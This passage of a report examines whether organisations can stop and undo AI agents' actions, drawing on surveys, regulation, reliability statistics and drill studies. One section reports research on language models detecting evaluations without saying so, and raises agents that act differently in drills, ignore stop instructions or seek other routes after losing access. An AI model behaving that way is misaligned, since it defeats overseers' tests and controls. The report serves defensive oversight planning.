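2. Reverse one credit, then 100, then all 20,000. Record how long each batch takes and how much it slows normal requests.
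3. Start the full batch well below the estimated spare capacity, and raise its speed in steps. Stop when normal requests become slower than an agreed limit.
4. Briefly reduce the database's capacity during the repair, then restore it. Check whether normal traffic recovers without help, and repeat with longer reductions.
5. Interrupt the script halfway and have a different employee resume it from the saved records.
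6. Compare every account with its correct final balance, including any purchases made during the repair.

Using a copy matters because a load test can itself cause a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues describe a peak load test of a core Twitter service that made requests queue up. The queue increased the work of clearing unused memory, which slowed the service and made the queue grow further. Operators reduced the load several times, eventually to its pre-test level, but the service did not recover until they restarted it.

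A reversal path that passes one test may still fail at a different speed or level of traffic. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues argue in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that finding these failures by testing is infeasible without first narrowing the huge range of possible conditions. The shop can first measure its capacity, normal load and retry limits, then concentrate its tests near the point where the repair would use up the spare capacity.

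Suppose the full batch produces these results:

| Outcome | Accounts |
|---|---|
| The script removed the credit once | 19,640 |
| The removal failed and the credit remains | 140 |
| The script removed the credit twice | 50 |
| The customer had spent the credit, so the script left the account for a person | 170 |

The script failed to remove the credit from 140 accounts and removed it twice from another 50, so 190 accounts are wrong. Comparing totals would show only 90 missing removals, because the shop would expect 19,830, excluding customers who had spent the credit, and the script made 19,740. The 50 extra removals offset 50 of the failures, so staff have to check each account. A key based on the original credit's transaction number would prevent the duplicates.

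The script handled more than 98 per cent of the accounts correctly, but 360 still need a person. At five minutes each, this is 30 hours of work. The shop has to include that time when it decides whether it met its target.

The shop can also use the test result to limit how fast its agents can add credits. If staff can reverse 5,000 credits within the target, and detection, decision and containment together take 100 minutes, the agents combined should be able to add no more than 50 credits a minute.

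## Who tests reversal, and who requires it?

Few organisations say they regularly test whether they could stop an AI system, and there is even less evidence about whether they could undo its actions. The main European and American rules deal more with stopping a system than with repairing what it has done. The evidence comes from surveys, AI developers' statements about themselves, government guidance, EU law and a US bill. The surveys record what people said about their own organisations, and most came from companies that sell recovery, security, compliance or AI products.

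### Surveys on stopping an AI system

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems, asked people in those professions how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports the answers of 681 people in Europe. Of these, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said within half an hour. The other 20 per cent presumably gave a longer time or said it was impossible, so only about half of those with an answer thought their organisation could stop a system within 30 minutes. The agent in the supplier-records drill would overwrite 90 records in that time.

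Respondents who didn't know the answer may still work for organisations with good stop procedures. A privacy officer, for example, may never have needed to ask how long an engineer takes to shut an agent down. But one in five respondents also didn't know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm, which suggests that some organisations had not settled who had authority either.

ISACA's worldwide poll of more than 3,400 people had similar results. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026), 56 per cent were unsure how long a halt would take, and 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. In ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12 per cent said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. This is the most direct figure on testing, but it could include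 organisations that run only containment exercises, without testing reversal.

A much higher figure for US banks, in the headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), is misleading because it adds together two answers to one survey question. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI-related risk their bank was least prepared for. Thirty-four per cent chose kill-switch protocols, the procedures for shutting a model down, and 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators.

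Even the 34 per cent figure does not show how many banks lack a kill switch. A banker whose bank had a working kill switch could still consider it the weakest area, and one whose bank had none could consider another area weaker.

Two other figures became more alarming as people repeated them. *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), from the market research company IDC, says that 60 per cent of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and 35 per cent cannot shut down a rogue agent. IDC attributes both figures to "IDC research", but other companies had already published the same numbers.

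The 35 per cent figure appeared in a press release from WRITER, which sells AI agents to businesses. Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees for WRITER between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, according to its *Case Study*. The press release says 35 per cent of executives "aren't very confident" that they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was harming their company. That wording could include executives who were fairly confident.

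The claim then changed in stages. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) described the 35 per cent as executives who "couldn't immediately" pull the plug. By May, *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) described them as organisations that cannot shut down a rogue agent once they have deployed it, which is close to IDC's wording in September. WRITER's survey page (2026) gives a lower figure, 23 per cent, for executives who "can't stop a rogue agent".

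The 60 per cent matches a figure in Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*, based on a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, wrote that 60 per cent "cannot terminate misbehaving agents quickly". In the full report, Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, 40 per cent have a kill switch, so the 60 per cent are probably those without one. Kiteworks also says that every organisation surveyed had agentic AI on its roadmap, so the 60 per cent may include some that had not yet deployed any agents.

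### Surveys on recovery

Economist Enterprise, the business services arm of The Economist Group, asked more directly about undoing what agents do. Its *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) summarises a survey of 804 business leaders in nine countries, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. All were vice-presidents or higher at companies that used AI agents and had annual revenue of at least US$500 million. Rubrik, which sells software for undoing agents' mistakes, supported the study.

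Thirty per cent said they had robust, tested ways to roll back harmful agent actions, and 43 per cent said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident. The summary does not define "robust" or "tested". An executive might have answered yes because engineers had practised restoring an earlier version of an agent, as AWS advises, even if nobody had ever corrected a record the agent changed.

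Thirty per cent of these executives reported a tested way to undo an agent's actions. Only 12 per cent of ISACA's respondents reported a regularly tested way to stop an AI system, although stopping a system is usually easier than undoing what it has done. This may be because Economist Enterprise surveyed senior leaders at large companies that already used agents, while ISACA polled auditors, security staff and other specialists. Senior leaders may also be more optimistic than the people who would have to carry out the procedure.

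Economist Enterprise also found that 95 per cent of organisations had recovery-time targets, but nearly half of the targets were informal or loosely defined. Staff in the supplier-records drill could not tell from a target such as "restore service quickly" whether they had to correct the bank details before the 16:00 payment run.

In another survey, 94 per cent of IT decision-makers were confident that their disaster recovery plans covered agentic AI, while 32 per cent tested those plans monthly. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reported these figures in April, and they come from Keepit's *New survey highlights gap between perceived AI readiness and tested disaster recovery* (2026). Keepit, which sells cloud backups, sponsored the survey. Foundry, a media and marketing company, conducted it online between 19 November and 15 December 2025, with 301 respondents in Australia, France, Germany,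 New Zealand, the UK and the US. They worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to Keepit's *Agentic AI is moving fast*.

The 32 per cent is the share of organisations that test their disaster recovery plans every month. Most of the others also test their plans, since Keepit's *The illusion of control* reports that only 1 per cent rarely or never did so. But these are general disaster recovery tests, and organisations may be practising recovery from a failed server or a ransomware attack rather than from an agent's error.

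The 94 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because 52 per cent of respondents in the same survey had doubts about whether their plans covered agentic AI. At least 46 per cent must therefore have expressed both confidence and doubt (94 + 52 − 100). Respondents' average rating of their readiness for agent-related scenarios was 3.16 out of 5.

Keepit also has data on what organisations restore, which is better evidence of behaviour than stated confidence. It found that organisations restored productivity applications, such as Microsoft 365, four times as often as identity systems, which manage staff accounts and logins. An agent that deleted staff accounts could therefore damage a system that few responders have practised restoring, and lock responders out of the other systems they need to repair.

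Publicity about failures did not seem to change these habits. Keepit looked for an increase in restorations after the solar flares of May 2024, the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 and the Microsoft outages of October 2025, and found none. Organisations may have had no data to recover, but there was also no sign that these events prompted them to check their backups.

### What AI developers declare

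Companies that build AI models, unlike those that use agents, may need to withdraw a faulty model from millions of users at once. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded in 2025 that the Chinese developer Z.ai claimed to have run at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months. Z.ai also reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It said it had an emergency plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock, but it had not published the plan.

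The Future of Life Institute again asked companies about emergency response for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence collected up to 3 June. The questionnaire listed five measures, and companies could select any they had in place or write their own answer.

| Developer | Answer on emergency response |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Selected all five measures: a tested 12-hour model rollback, a tested way to restrict a model's capabilities, a full live drill or simulation, a formal response plan, and 24-hour government contacts |
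| OpenAI | Described its response plans, on-call staff and ability to roll back models, and gave one example of a real rollback |
| Anthropic | Referred to its published policies |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | The index shows no answer |

Z.ai declared the most emergency measures of these five developers, but it was also among the hardest to check. Its answer repeats the options on the form, without saying what the drill simulated, how long staff took or what went wrong. Z.ai was also the only one of the five without a published safety framework, which explains how a company will manage severe risks from its models. Its overall grade was D−, the lowest of the five.

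OpenAI's example is from 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The withdrawal changed only later replies, just as restoring an earlier version of an agent changes only its later actions. A 12-hour limit would also be far too long for many agents. If only a rollback could stop the supplier-records agent, and the rollback took the full 12 hours, the agent could overwrite 2,160 records.

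Published frameworks do not fill this gap in the evidence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores cover only written commitments, and the researchers warn that a company's practice may differ.

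Several of these companies have since revised their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute still found that some lacked independent audits or did not make clear who could make important decisions. It could not tell, for instance, which body within Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of senior executives. Anyone running an exercise would have to establish that before measuring how long the decision takes.

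The frameworks may matter more as laws refer to them. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB-53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. California might have grounds to fine a developer for skipping an annual reversal drill, but only if the developer had promised the drill in its framework.

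### Guidance, laws and a bill

Some governments advise organisations to make sure they can reverse an agent's actions. The legal duties are narrower and mostly apply to systems used for particular purposes.

| Measure | Status | Way to stop the system | Test | Reversal of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from six cyber agencies | Advice, May 2026 | Recommended | Recommended for incident response | Recommended, but with no specific test |
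| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Required | Provider must test the system before sale or first use | People must be able to reverse the system's output, but there is no general duty to repair later effects |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Law in force | Required | Annual test of continuity arrangements, which cover shutdown | Exchanges must be able to cancel or correct trades in exceptional cases |
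| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, still a proposal on 8 September 2026 | Government could order a shutdown | None in IDC's summary | None in IDC's summary |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner cyber agencies go furthest in addressing reversal. They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They say a person should approve any action where an error could have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

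The agencies also tell organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would probably not let an agent change suppliers' bank details. The agencies recommend testing incident response, but they do not describe how to test whether a particular action is reversible. The guidance is not legally binding.

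**The EU AI Act** imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them and bring them to a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The agents in the supplier-records and Adler examples would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

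Article 14 also says the people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A bank employee could use this power to overturn a loan refusal. The Act's examples of output are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so this provision fits a single decision better than the changes an agent makes across several databases. If the refusal had already led another system to close the applicant's account, overturning the refusal would not necessarily reopen the account.

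Providers must test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. These tests should show whether the stop procedure works when the provider uses it. The Act does not require a customer's night-shift staff to find the control, decide to use it and repair the damage.

These duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

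**EU rules on algorithmic trading.** Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, EU investment firms that trade by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange where they trade. They must also be able to identify which algorithm sent each order. Every year, they must test their business continuity arrangements, which include a policy for using the kill function and a way to shut an algorithm down.

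Cancelling unexecuted orders, like clearing an agent's queue, does not undo completed actions, and completed trades can be expensive. American Banker reports that the US trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program in August 2012 and lost $440 million within 45 minutes. A kill function could have cancelled any waiting orders, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

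A separate EU law, the MiFID II directive, requires exchanges to be able to cancel, vary or correct trades in exceptional cases. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring the reversal of effects on other parties. A firm that made a mistake cannot rely on having its trades cancelled, because the power belongs to the exchange, which also has to consider the firms on the other side of each trade. Most businesses that use AI agents have no institution that could cancel their completed transactions with outsiders.

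The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on models in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told the newspaper that regulators still expect each bank to name a person who is responsible for a model and can stop or redirect it.

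The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a similar power. IDC says the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down certain AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, a term the bill does not define. Fines could reach $20 million a day. A company might need a working stop control to comply with an order, but IDC mentions no duty to rehearse a shutdown or to repair what the system had done.

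A sudden shutdown can also create problems. Sultan Meghji, a consultant and former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments, without a fallback, would itself be an operational incident. He recommends slowing the system first, then restricting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only as a last resort. If a shutdown order stopped an agent halfway through paying 400 suppliers, staff would have to find out who had received money, recover any wrong payments, and pay the rest without paying anyone twice.

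## What does a passed drill prove?

Organisations that told surveyors they had tested their recovery procedures may have passed only one or two tests. A pass shows that a reversal path can work, but it is weaker evidence that the path will work next time. This section uses methods from medical statistics and reliability engineering to judge how weak that evidence is. It also draws on studies of exercises for airline pilots and hospital staff, and on two studies of whether language models recognise when they are being tested. None of these studies tested a reversal drill with an AI agent.

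### A few passes in a row

Suppose the manufacturer runs its supplier-records drill once a quarter and passes every time. If the path has the same probability *p* of failing in each drill, and the drills are independent, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

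| Drills passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability | Time needed at one drill a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | One quarter |
| 4 | 52.7% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22.1% | 3 years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | Nearly 15 years |

Even if the reversal path passes all four drills in its first year, the manufacturer can't rule out that it fails about half the time, because a path that unreliable would still pass all four about one time in twenty.

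Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a common shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at 3/*n*. It is accurate for large numbers, but for four drills it gives 75 per cent. They also object that any such bound ignores what people already know. In their main example, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical scans, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. But the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients, and combining that knowledge with the new results lowered the bound to 0.11 per cent.

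Earlier experience may be a reason for more caution about a reversal path. Suppose 3 of the manufacturer's 10 other reversal procedures failed their first drill. If it treats these as 3 failures in 10 comparable trials and adds this path's 4 passes, the estimated chance of failure in the next drill is 3/14, or 21 per cent. The four passes alone would give an estimate of zero. The manufacturer has to judge whether the other procedures are similar enough to count. Claiming to know nothing would also require judgement, because two standard starting assumptions that statisticians consider neutral give different estimates after four passes, 17 and 10 per cent.

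Real drills also rarely meet the conditions behind the formula. Staff learn from each drill and fix the problems it exposes, so twelve drills test twelve slightly different paths. If the same skilled administrator is on duty every time, the results may not apply to her colleagues. If only 2 of the 12 drills took place at night, the upper bound on the night-time failure rate is 78 per cent, because only those two are comparable.

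The manufacturer could run its restoration script 59 times in one afternoon on a copy of the finance system. The runs would provide useful evidence about the script, but they would all use the same software and data, and none would test whether the manager can be reached by phone.

A failed drill is easier to interpret than a passed one. A single failure proves that the path can fail, and the responders can usually find out why.

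### Faults that arise between drills

The formula for repeated passes assumes a constant failure probability. But logins expire and software changes, so a path is more likely to work the day after a test than a year later. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* contrasts these two ways of modelling safety equipment. One assumes a constant chance of failure each time someone needs the equipment. The other, developed mainly for hardware, averages the time the equipment spends broken.

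Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the second model for equipment such as a shutdown valve, which may sit unused until an emergency. Applied to a reversal path, it works as follows:

1. A test finds and repairs every fault, so the path works at time 0.
2. Hidden faults then arise at a constant rate *L*. By time *t*, the path is broken with probability 1 − e^(−*Lt*).
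3. The next test, at time *T*, returns this probability to zero.

On a graph, the probability climbs and drops like the teeth of a saw, as The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) illustrates. Its average over one interval is:

average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−*LT*)) / (*LT*)

If a hidden fault arises once every two years on average, *L* is 0.5 a year:

| Interval between tests | Average unavailability | Probability that the path is broken just before a test |
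|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Three months | 6.0% | 11.8% |
| Six months | 11.5% | 22.1% |
| One year | 21.3% | 39.3% |

For short intervals, the average is close to *LT*/2, so testing twice as often roughly halves the time the path spends broken.

At this fault rate, the manufacturer would pass all four quarterly tests in a year 61 per cent of the time. On average, it would pass seven or eight tests before failing one, so it can't learn the fault rate of a single path quickly. A company with 20 similar procedures could pool its results, since it would expect about nine failures in a year of quarterly tests.

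The accuracy of the calculation depends on the fault rate used. The 61508 Association warns that the failure rates of similar components commonly vary by a factor of up to three in either direction. With quarterly tests, that would put average unavailability anywhere between 2 and 17 per cent. The fault rate for a reversal path is probably not constant either, because many faults arrive with a software release or a reorganisation.

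The model also assumes that a test finds every fault. The 61508 Association has a separate category for dangerous faults that neither automatic checks nor periodic tests reveal. For example, a drill that always uses bank details will never reveal a broken procedure for restoring deleted suppliers. If one fault in ten is of this kind, such faults arise at a rate of 0.05 a year. After five years, there is a 22 per cent chance that the path contains at least one, however often staff repeat the same drill.

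Tests can create faults too. Lecture material from MIT OpenCourseWare lists examples such as testing the wrong component and reconnecting equipment incorrectly. After a reversal drill, an engineer might give the agent broader permissions than before, or forget to remove the block on payments. If each drill had a 5 per cent chance of leaving the reversal path broken, average unavailability with quarterly tests would rise from 6 to about 11 per cent. Testing more often could never bring it below 5 per cent.

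A drill also occupies people who might be needed for a real error. If it makes the path unavailable for a time *d*, the total unavailability is roughly *LT*/2 + *d*/*T*, which is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*d*/*L*)

If *L* is 0.5 a year and 12 hours are lost to each drill, the best interval between drills is about 27 days. Tables from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, give optimum intervals of this kind for plant components. The formula leaves out the cost of the drill, so a company might sensibly choose a longer interval for a live exercise.

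### How a drill differs from a real error

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that a drill resembles a real incident, partly because staff who expect an exercise may respond better than they otherwise would. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested this in a flight simulator. They trained 20 airline pilots to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and then gave each pilot the same stall twice. The pilots knew when one of the stalls would happen. Before the other, the researchers told them that the next part of the experiment was about disorientation, then distracted them with a question just as the stall began.

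| | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.02 seconds | 4.12 seconds |
| Pilots who correctly began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

No pilot met more of the four performance criteria in the unexpected stall than in the expected one. The distraction probably caused part of the delay. All 20 pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* reports that Casner and colleagues also found slower responses and more procedural mistakes when they surprised 18 pilots with abnormal events.

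These delays lasted seconds, so they are a poor basis for predicting how many minutes a finance manager would lose. But they support keeping the time of a drill secret, as the manufacturer does. The manufacturer could also choose the date at random from a three-month period. Announced drills are still useful for finding faults, because staff who cannot repair the records after preparing are unlikely to manage it when taken by surprise.

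Synthetic supplier records may lack the complications of real ones, such as two bank accounts, an unfinished legal dispute, or a link to an old purchasing system. Yue's agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox before it failed on her real one. Facebook's earlier drills had a similar gap because they never simulated losing the whole backbone.

The manufacturer can reduce the problem by copying the structure of randomly chosen real suppliers and replacing their names and account numbers. If 5 per cent of real suppliers have a certain complication, a sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of missing it, and a sample of 59 has just under a 5 per cent chance. Three hundred records made from one simple template would never include it. Staff should also list the systems that read real supplier records and check that each one reads the synthetic records too, because the drill can't show whether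 an error can spread to a system that doesn't read them.

Changing the kind of error between drills should stop staff from memorising one answer. Landman and colleagues cite advice from the International Civil Aviation Organization to vary the type and timing of training scenarios. They consider the advice sensible but say further research is needed to confirm whether it makes pilots perform better when surprised.

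Varied drills are harder to compare, because a faster repair may only mean that the problem was easier. The manufacturer could repeat one standard drill each year to measure its progress and draw the others at random from a list. With four kinds of error, three shifts and two batch sizes, the list would have 24 combinations. With random selection, a run of passes is evidence about the whole list rather than one scenario, though not about errors that nobody thought to include.

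A language model may detect signs that it is being tested and act differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for such detection in six models whose internal workings are open to researchers, comparing their internal activity when reading real users' messages and when reading questions from standard tests. A simple measure of that activity could tell the two apart in every model, scoring above 0.7 at each model's best layer on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

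The models rarely mentioned being evaluated. Another model checked their responses for signs of this awareness and found none in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses. The internal measure also poorly predicted which responses would contain such a remark. Staff who search an agent's messages for the word "test" could therefore easily miss an agent that has detected the drill.

These experiments used conversations and test questions, not agents with access to business software. They also did not show that the models behaved worse when they detected no test. Still, the concern already affects professional evaluations. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

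An agent can also become more aware that it is being tested as the test goes on. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave AI characters a series of scenarios in one continuous conversation. The characters often recognised the evaluation, and the signs of this became stronger as the conversation went on. One character, designed to be sceptical, called it a "lightning round". The researchers ran each item only once per character and describe the results as illustrative. Even so, a company that drills an agent several times should start each drill in a new session, without memories of the last one.

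Most of a reversal drill does not depend on the agent's honesty. When controllers replace the model's response with a scripted tool call, the wrong bank details reach the finance system whether or not the model suspects a test, and staff have to notice and repair them as usual. But an agent that suspects a test may behave differently, so good behaviour in a drill is weak evidence of how often the agent would make the error, whether it would obey an instruction to stop, or whether it would try another route after losing access. For containment, the company should therefore test controls outside the conversation, such as disabling the agent's login, while the agent is still trying to act.

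### Do exercises improve later performance?

The clearest measured improvement comes from hospital pharmacies in Switzerland. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes two exercises at each of four pharmacies, at least four months apart. The scenarios were a major road accident and a terrorist attack, each with about 50 casualties. Four assessors recorded what the staff did.

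| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected actions completed | 69% | 84% |
| Average quality of actions, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Time to gather the crisis team | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved the one it had. This suggests that an exercise can expose a missing plan as well as give staff practice. But all four pharmacies took part in both exercises, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved anyway. The second result also came from an exercise, and by then staff knew what the assessors would look for.

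Evidence from a real emergency is less clear. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises for an attack with many casualties. Exercise Elsa was a discussion. In Exercise Socrates, staff carried out their roles in real time with simulated patients. Two months later, a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 people who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, nearly all of whom had responded in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

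People who had taken part in exercises rated their own training at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others, a moderately large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They rated their own response to the attack at 4.06, compared with 3.94, but this difference of about 0.15 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone in both groups said their role had been clear. Of 18 such comparisons, only the one for personal training showed a reliable difference between the groups.

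Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. All the ratings were people's opinions of themselves and their organisations, collected months later. The researchers did not assign people to the exercises at random, and those who volunteered for the survey may have had unusual experiences. But the comparison could also understate the benefit, because staff who had missed the exercises worked alongside colleagues who had attended, and some said they had relied on those colleagues.

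The interviews give more specific evidence that the exercises helped. One responder said they would not have kept operating-theatre space for patients with head injuries without Socrates. Another said that managers used a new plan for distributing casualties on the night only because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Of those who attended Socrates, 86 per cent said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 per cent of those who attended Elsa. This suggests that practical exercises like Socrates help more than discussions like Elsa, though the two groups overlapped and did different jobs.

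The wider literature offers only limited, indirect evidence for companies that use AI agents. *Incidence management system of the healthcare institutions for disaster management* cites a systematic review which concluded, from limited evidence, that hospital drills could familiarise staff with procedures and identify problems. Hospital staff and finance clerks both have to find the right people and follow an unfamiliar procedure under pressure, but a hospital exercise can't show whether practice helps anyone trace an agent's changes through several databases.

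### When to test again

A drill result applies only to the agent, systems and people that took part. The company should record the model and prompt versions, the agent's tools and permissions, the amount of data, and who responded. When one of these changes, staff can see which part of the result no longer applies and retest it.

| Change | What may have stopped working | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|---|
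| Model or prompt | Alerts designed for the old agent's errors, or its response to a stop | Inject a new kind of error and contain the agent |
| Tools | The reversal path, if a new tool has effects that nobody can undo | Use each new tool on a synthetic record, then reverse the action |
| Permissions | Limits on what the agent can damage, or the responders' own access | Try the agent's new rights, then repair a record with the responders' logins |
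| Data volume | Repairs that used to finish before a deadline | Repeat the load test at the new size |
| Staff or suppliers | Contacts, logins and practical knowledge | Hold an unannounced drill with the new people on duty |

Small changes are easy to overlook. AWS warns that a new prompt can fundamentally change what an agent does, so it shouldn't be treated as low-risk just because it involves no new code. Data can grow without anyone making a decision, so the company needs a threshold for testing again. If a full repair took half the available time in the last test, the company might retest once the number of records has grown by 50 per cent, well before the repair would miss its deadline.

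Staff changes add up in a similar way. If a reversal depends on one administrator and one manager, and each has a 25 per cent chance of leaving within a year, the chance that both will still be there at the end of it is 56 per cent. Those who stay may forget the procedure. One Manchester responder panicked at first, then found a card with instructions and "fell into training mode", but did not know whether this would have worked six months after the exercise.

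A company can't run a full drill after every change. To decide which test is worthwhile, let *c* be the probability that the change broke the path, *e* the number of serious errors expected per year, *t* the time in years until the next scheduled test, *H* the extra loss if the path fails during an error, and *K* the cost of testing now. As a rough rule, the company should test now if:

*c* × *e* × *t* × *H* > *K*

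Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the path, the company expects three serious errors a year, and the next test is two months away. If a broken path would add £60,000 (*H*) to the cost of an error, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 3 × 1/6 × £60,000 = £3,000. That justifies a £500 test on a copy, but not a £5,000 live drill. If the company also let the agent approve payments, *H* might rise to £200,000 and the expected cost to £10,000, which would justify the live drill too.

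Scheduled tests are still necessary because some changes happen without the company's knowledge, such as a supplier altering its software or a certificate expiring. According to AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, faults build up between infrequent tests, and teams that test components separately can miss failures of the whole workflow. NHS England requires hospitals to test communications every six months, hold a discussion exercise every year, and run a major live exercise every three years. The manufacturer could similarly supplement its monthly restoration in a copy with a quarterly test of logins and stop controls and a yearly live drill.
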